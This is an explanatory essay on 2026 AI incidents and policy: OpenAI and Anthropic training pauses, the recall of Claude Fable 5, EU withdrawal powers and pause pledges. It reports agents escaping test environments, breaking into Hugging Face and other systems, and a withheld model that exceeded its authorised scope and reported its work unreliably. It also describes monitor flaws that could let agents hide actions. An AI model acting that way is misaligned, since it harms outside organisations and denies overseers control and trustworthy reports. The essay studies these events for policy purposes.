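*q* × *L*′ + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *p* × *r* × *H* > *L*.

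In the earlier example, the developer's share of the avoided harm was worth $0.5 billion and a voluntary withdrawal cost it $1.5 billion. If an order would cost $3 billion, because it lasts longer and frightens investors, the developer should withdraw the model first once *q*, the probability of an order, exceeds 40 percent. If an order would also cost $1.5 billion, the developer gains nothing by withdrawing first, however likely the order is. Anthropic had reason to expect a low *q* before 12 June, because no government had ever ordered such a withdrawal, but later developers cannot expect the same. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that similar restrictions could return and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

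The threat may also make developers less open about their models' dangers. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's hacking abilities as a reason for caution, and those warnings helped make its product the target. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had written the government's case for it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that companies would tell the government less about their models in future. If that happens, officials would have a way to enforce withdrawals but less of the information they need to decide when to use it.

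The withdrawal caused fairly little disruption. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so probably few customers had come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. A British member of parliament said hospitals in his country had already been using the model, but there are no reports that its loss harmed patients. If the model had been on the market for a year, the order might have met protests like those that brought back GPT-4o.

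The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, so cutting off its users removed the danger. The episode did not depend on the model's own behaviour, since a misused model does not try to stay in service. If the danger had come from the model's own aims, the order would have been incomplete, because it restricted access but did not forbid American employees of Anthropic to keep running the model inside the company. The terms of return would also have been harder to meet. Testers could check the new classifier by repeating Amazon's requests and counting how many it blocked, but a model that recognised such a test could behave well until the government lifted the order.

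## The training pauses and the cancelled release of 2026

From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work on their models, mostly in response to what the models had done unprompted. The recall of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was about misuse by people. No government ordered the halts, which affected training, testing and unreleased models rather than products that customers were using.

Most of the stops followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was evaluating models with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, acting on their own through software tools. OpenAI later reported that they got out, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into other organisations' systems. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers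 and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes two further incidents on 19 July. Agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure in both and stole company credentials in one. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

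| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks for the environments |
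| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Customer products and attacks on its own defences by AI agents | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's first pause and the hold on its largest run

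OpenAI had already paused access to one model because of the model's behaviour before the company announced its own part in the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company had been using internally on a limited scale. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. It failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

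The attack led to a much wider stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then decided task by task what could resume.

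OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does, and it is the method that led to GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI considered these runs among its riskiest work because they can give an advanced model both tools and a connection to sensitive systems.

The models' conduct was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, could hack well enough to reach the "Critical" level in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, and concluded on 7 August that the model might have reached it. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Altman's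 words fit that interpretation but do not confirm it.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say in its announcement how much would be enough. Many other Astra tasks were also on hold that day, pending a move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

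OpenAI lost research time to the pause. The company reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figures. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding engineers' time and the delay to new models. The new monitoring also permanently adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

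If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This places the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of Merck's handling of Vioxx. Such a rule is easier to accept for a single training run, though, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time and customers don't notice the pause.

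### The September pause

News reports give different dates for the next incident. NDTV gives 2 September, but OpenAI's post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date also matches OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date is probably a typing error.

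By 20 September OpenAI had cut off its most advanced models from the live internet during training. The models practised browsing in what the company calls an offline world, built from stored web pages. One model found an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to get out. It then contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says its monitoring caught the incident.

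In its post, OpenAI gave only the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* suggests a different trigger. OpenAI also disclosed that week that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies.

The pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI said it covered all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The restriction seems to have applied only inside the company, since OpenAI's announcement of the restart mentions internal inference but not customers.

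During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for weaknesses in the research environments. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to confine them, and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

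Using the models this way carried some risk, but a pause without it would have left those flaws in place. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is a narrower claim than saying the models could not get out, and it means safety depends on the monitors detecting an escape and on staff or software stopping it in time.

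The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after repairing the flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, but did not announce this until 23 October. Training will continue without live internet access until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the restriction to the whole series of incidents, not just the one in September.

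The pause stopped training for 11 days, and the tests used a large but undisclosed amount of computing power. OpenAI has reserved more computing power for continuous testing, and the results now form part of the "safety cases" it uses to decide whether training can proceed. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough.

The company also made it easier to stop research. The Insider's November article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research task within 35 seconds of a decision. The software that runs a model must get permission from this system before each response. The monitoring model can trigger a halt itself, and if the central system fails, every request stops until it works again. At the time, the automatic stop covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it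 to the rest within days. A person still has to decide when a halted task may restart.

### What METR and Redwood Research had checked

Two outside organisations had examined parts of OpenAI's safeguards before training resumed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack and published their own report on 26 August. They also tried a closer form of inspection, in which their researchers worked inside the company.

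The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the inspection, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, and both could consult OpenAI's internal code, documents and some of its technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's programming agents bypass security limits and act with all of a user's permissions.

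OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use. The evaluators had not verified those repairs when they published their summary on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. They inspected the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and finished almost six weeks before the September escape, so their inspection could not show whether OpenAI's later containment work was sufficient.

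The terms also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They could not disclose the removed information themselves. There are good reasons to keep an unfixed security flaw secret, and both organisations expect more openness in future evaluations. But on 1 October, almost all the public evidence that training was safe to resume came from OpenAI.

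### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun selling on 3 September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Both faults matter for an agent that works unsupervised, because a user who gets an unreliable report may not discover that the agent exceeded its instructions.

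Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. If that persistence also led it to exceed its limits, OpenAI would have to change how the model approaches tasks in general, which probably means more training. It could not solve the problem by switching off one feature, as xAI could have done with Grok's image editor.

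GPT-6 Astra appears to have stayed on sale. Jain's explanation concerned only the new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives pauses in internal training and the holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how the company is slowing down, and mentions no withdrawal of a released model. OpenAI still launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, within days of the cancellation. The November post says that OpenAI holds models back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", so it could still release GPT-6.1 Astra later.

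OpenAI has not said what the cancellation cost, but it almost certainly cost much less than withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have. Nobody had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra or become attached to it, and customers still had the older model.

The invented developer in the earlier example had a financial reason to withdraw its model for 30 days only if the warning had more than a 15 percent chance of being right.

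If the warning instead concerns an unreleased successor that would have raised revenue by a tenth, or $5 million a day, holding it back for 30 days costs $150 million. That is a tenth of what the withdrawal cost, so the developer should delay the release if the warning has more than a 1.5 percent chance of being right. For the same harm, the developer will therefore act on far weaker evidence before a release than after it.

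Delaying the successor has less of a cost advantage over withdrawing the old model if the delay is long. Holding the successor back for a year would cost about $1.8 billion, more than withdrawing the old model for a month. A rival's new model might also draw customers away from the old one during the delay. OpenAI could reduce both losses by releasing other models, as it did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

A developer that cancels a release has also paid for most of the training. In Arkes and Blumer's study, most students who were told that an uncompetitive aircraft was 90 percent complete chose to finish it. OpenAI stopped at a similar point, but it loses less than a company that abandons an aircraft, because it can continue training the same model or reuse what it learned.

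Cancelling a release does not remove every danger the model poses. The July attack came from models under evaluation, and a cancelled model can still act on the company's own systems if staff keep using it. The limits on internal use have to protect against that.

### Anthropic's halts in August and its delay in November

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The next day, Kahn (2026) listed this as a temporary pause in some AI training.

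Halting evaluations removes the setting in which the models did harm, but while the halt lasts, the developer learns less about what they can do. Stopping particular training environments has less of this drawback because work can continue in safer ones.

Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This is consistent with the August halts, which stopped certain activities rather than the training of a whole model. But OpenAI held back its largest run that month, and Anthropic announced nothing comparable until the end of November.

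On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

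The delay therefore shows that a company may slow down without a new scandal, but it does not show how a company would respond to one. Anthropic is using the time to repair its systems, where it has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, and to move staff into safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledged that it will make up for some of the lost time.

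Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible but is the outlet's interpretation.

### Whether the stops show that developers will act

On a favourable reading, these decisions show that developers will stop when their models misbehave, even at a commercially awkward time. In August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike delays to a flagship model. Yet OpenAI interrupted its most important training twice in three months and held back a new model. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after a listing that had raised $81.3 billion. Nobody forced the companies to stop, though they may also have been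 responding to their employees' fears or to their own chief executives' calls for a slower pace.

The listings are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid another attack on an outside business, which could bring lawsuits and frighten investors. In the earlier calculation, the July attack raised *s*, the share of any future harm that OpenAI could expect to bear. A short pause may therefore have been profitable as well as responsible.

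Sceptics can point out that the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. The two OpenAI pauses of known length lasted 14 and 11 days. Within OpenAI's own structure, a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI announced the October restart 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not object beforehand.

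OpenAI's record on disclosure supports some of this suspicion. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like those that led to the July attack. OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the public learned of the German case only after the same kind of behaviour had done more damage elsewhere. When a company can keep an incident private, it faces no outside pressure in deciding whether the incident warrants a stop.

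The pauses were short, but that is a weaker objection. A pause should last as long as the repair takes, and OpenAI found and fixed real flaws in those 11 days. It matters more that the September work improved containment (the barriers around the models, the monitoring and the means of stopping them) but did not establish that the models were no longer inclined to look for a way out.

OpenAI acknowledges in its November post that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on barriers and monitoring. It resumed training three days after announcing that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorised scope well enough for release. Resuming training while withholding the release is consistent if the barriers hold, because a model in training has far less access than one on sale. But the restart therefore depended on the quality of the repairs,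 which METR and Redwood had not verified.

Commercial pressure did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from stopping, and on this evidence a developer that catches its models breaking into other people's systems will probably interrupt some of its work. The evidence does not show whether a developer would withdraw a model that customers already depend on. Both companies gave up research time, computing power and some future sales, but their existing products continued to earn money. Taking GPT-6 Astra off the market would have been a much harder test, and OpenAI never said publicly that the summer's incidents required it.

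## What governments can order, and how often they have

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart training in 2026. A government with the legal power could make that decision for them, and several governments have already forced an AI company to cut off users. Most relied on laws written for other purposes, such as data protection or export control. The European Union (EU) has a power designed for AI models, but there is no sign that the EU had used it by early December 2026.

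### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban such processing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had not told people about it. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

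OpenAI could not serve Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access throughout Italy the next day. In April the Garante published its conditions for restoring the service, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April, after four weeks. By then OpenAI had explained more fully how it used personal data, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age, but it did not have to retrain the model.

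The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT, using data on more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they estimated that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round the block rose at the same time, so the recovery may mean that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT, or only that they had regained access to it.

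In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose makers had claimed that European law did not apply to them. But privacy law would give a regulator little basis for withdrawing a model that handled personal data properly but helped people make weapons.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does so through its AI Office, which has sole authority over them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

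*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking back or disabling what customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because customers never hold a copy.

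Before the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission withdraw a model without first evaluating it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the power more cautiously, as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* notes that companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. A court would probably ask why a smaller measure was not enough, so in practice the Commission would want strong evidence before it acted.

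The European Commission can gather evidence in stages, starting with formal requests for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Before requesting a measure, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and can make promises offered there legally binding. The Commission describes less formal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for when those talks fail.

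Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If a company earns all its money from one model and a fifth of it in the EU, leaving the EU market for 55 days would cost it as much as the maximum fine, and paying the fine would be cheaper than a longer withdrawal. This estimate ignores further fines and damage to reputation. The fine would also be a stronger deterrent for Google, which earns most of its turnover from other products.

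### What the Commission has done so far

On 11 September 2026, when asked about OpenAI's escaped agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office's actual steps have been much smaller. It sent its first formal questions to AI companies in late August, covering security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November, 96 days after gaining its powers, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials were still analysing the answers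 to the first set. She said an investigation was possible but requests for information always came first, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty may be that the power to withdraw concerns models on the market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards should also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors (Toh (2026), *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*).

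### State laws in America

Congress had passed no general law on the most capable AI models by September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Some states have responded by writing their own. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans, incident reports and penalties. Neither law expressly lets an official order a dangerous model out of service.

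An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would have had to describe in advance when it would use the shutdown and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

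Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 without SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which create a framework for independent evaluations and audits. California may learn more about dangerous models as a result, but its officials would still need another legal ground to stop one.

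Florida is trying to restrict OpenAI through consumer protection law. On 28 September 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The motion is part of a lawsuit he filed in June, which accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. The motion would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

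Uthmeier's lawyers built much of their case on OpenAI's own warnings. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them, and the motion quotes similar remarks by a board member and the chief scientist. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's openness about danger gave officials material to use against it, as Anthropic's warnings about Mythos did.

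The motion has had little visible effect. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet ruled, and there are no reports of a ruling since. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models, and it resumed three days later without the outside approval that Florida wanted. Even if Florida wins, an order might not cover the company's research in California. The consumer law behind the motion allows injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* says an order probably would not have force beyond Florida.

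### How long US agencies took to stop using Claude

A government can stop using a model even if it has no power over the developer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that already relied on it six months to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Nobody claimed that Claude had to be removed because of a new fault, but the order tested how quickly a government could stop using a model its staff used every day.

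| Department or agency | How it used Claude | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Available to all staff since December 2025 | Officials moved immediately to disable it |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | They switched easily to OpenAI and Google tools |
| State | One of several models in a chatbot used by thousands | Officials planned to remove it and keep the other models |
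| NASA | One trial chatbot and another in preparation | NASA had no clear substitute |
| Defense | Military work, including on national security systems | Use could continue for up to six months |

FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* is the source for the first response, and its *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* is the source for the details about Treasury, State and NASA. The State Department had an easier task because it had built its chatbot to work with several models. O'Brien and colleagues had similarly recommended agreeing on a substitute before release for customers that cannot tolerate an outage.

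The military took longest to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed Anthropic to keep serving his department for no more than six months, which would have ended in late August. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the department's final deadline as 30 September, about seven months after the order. Some time after an appeals court ruling on 25 September, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using the products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The department has not said how heavily it used Claude in the meantime.

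Seven months or more would be far too slow if a model were sabotaging military systems. But officials did not treat this as an emergency, and a department willing to accept more disruption could presumably have stopped using Anthropic's technology sooner. The government was also ambivalent about giving it up. Days before Hegseth called the company a risk to national security, he proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

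Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, so the company challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August, as the six months that most agencies had to find a replacement ran out, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation. She found that officials had wanted to punish the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also barred certain agencies from enforcing Trump's order, though the Pentagon would not have to resume work with Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*.

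On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers risks from "any person", so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling leaves the government wide discretion over which models it buys, but does not let the government withdraw a model from anyone else.

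Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Why governments hesitate

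On 26 September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The main argument for this position is rivalry with China. An American order cannot stop Chinese developers, so it may only give them customers and time. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *r*, the share of the harm that a withdrawal avoids. But the rivalry can also be a reason for a withdrawal, if officials fear that China will gain access to an American model. Officials reportedly had that fear about Mythos before they ordered the recall of Fable 5.

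Stopping a model also costs a country income. Anthropic's record quarterly revenue, reported in August, was $11.5 billion, or about $126 million a day. At that rate, withdrawing all its models for 30 days would cost nearly $4 billion in sales, not counting losses to businesses that depend on them. General rules have drawn a different economic objection. When OpenAI called for binding federal requirements in September, critics close to the White House said the largest companies wanted rules to protect their dominance, according to The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI*.

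Governments are also customers, and the removal of Claude suggests that they hesitate longest where they depend on a model most. An agency that has built a model into its daily work shares some of the developer's reluctance to withdraw it. It may also value the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as Mythos's ability to find flaws in software.

Officials also depend on the companies for evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as EU law requires, but Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The United States has a similar problem. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI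 point out that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who examined it had OpenAI's consent, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. They want Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, with the power to compel documents and testimony.

By the time Trump refused to slow the AI industry, his administration had already acted against single products, forcing the recall of Fable 5 and ordering its own agencies to stop using Claude. These positions can be reconciled because an order against one model leaves its American competitors free to take over the customers, so it does little to reduce the country's growth or help China. Such an order also lets officials choose the target, whereas a general rule would bind them as well.

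A rule based on how dangerous a model is would be better than this discretion. Both orders were against Anthropic, a company in open dispute with the administration. No comparable order against OpenAI is publicly known, although its agents had broken into another company's servers. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had already contained those agents and paused some of its work, while Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable 5. Still, the two orders don't show that the government would act against whichever model was most dangerous.

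### Acting on weak evidence

A government that knows little is often right to hold back. An order can take a useful service from millions of people over a small fault, which is probably what happened with Fable 5. A power to stop models on weak evidence is also easy to abuse. Lin found that the government had invoked national security against Anthropic without a sound basis for thinking the company would sabotage its models. If officials had needed only a suspicion, Anthropic would have found it harder to show that the real motive was punishment.

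In October, after a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks the evidence is already strong enough for companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. The comparison is imperfect, because the Hugging Face attack came from a test with reduced safeguards, so recalling products from customers would not have prevented it. But repeated escapes at two companies make it less likely that each was an isolated mistake.

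Another argument against restraint is that the evidence is weak partly because companies hold most of it and few officials can check what they hand over. A government that always waits for proof therefore gives companies a reason not to look for it. Merck benefited from this for years with Vioxx.

A short suspension avoids much of this dilemma. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model for 30 days costs $1.5 billion and avoids $50 billion of harm if the warning is right, so it is worthwhile for society above a 3 percent chance. Suppose instead that the government suspends the model for three days, at a cost of $0.15 billion, and its investigators can establish in that time whether the warning is right. If it is false, the model returns. If it is true, the suspension continues for the full 30 days. Where *p* is again the chance that the warning is right, suspension is worthwhile when

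*p* × $50 billion > *p* × $1.5 billion + (1 − *p*) × $0.15 billion.

That is true whenever *p* exceeds about 0.3 percent, a tenth of the earlier threshold. A government with fast and reliable investigators could therefore act on much weaker warnings without doing much damage when it was wrong. Without such investigators, a three-day suspension either ends before anyone knows whether the warning was right or has to be extended. The US government took 18 days to lift its controls on Fable 5, although it had its own testers and Anthropic's cooperation.

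## Whether promises to pause bind the companies that make them

Governments without fast, reliable investigators have to depend largely on AI companies' own promises. Several companies have promised to stop training or releasing models under certain conditions. Such a promise binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company more than it helped.

A company can sincerely promise to pause and later find that keeping the promise is no longer in its interest. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there should announce that it will never build dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses, even if the government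 meant what it announced.

A pledge to pause has the same weakness. The company gets most of the benefits early, when safety-minded people apply for jobs and officials start to trust it, but has to pause later, when it has a model it cannot make safe and competitors are close behind. As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow and difficult to change, so the strength of a pledge depends partly on who can rewrite it.

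### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

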